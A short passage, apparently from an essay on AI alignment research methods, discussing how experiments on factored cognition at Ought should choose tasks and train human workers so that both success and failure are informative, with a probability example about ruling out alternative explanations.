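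According to one of Wentworth's critics, Ought's early work looked for tasks on which success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks on which failure would refute factored cognition. That choice is reasonable if success is possible, but training the group first makes failure informative too, because a method that works would then have had a fair chance to succeed.

The value of success on a hard task depends on ruling out other explanations. If there were a 10% chance that one untrained worker remembers the answer or solves the whole problem alone, success would raise the experimenter's belief only to about 44%, instead of 90%.
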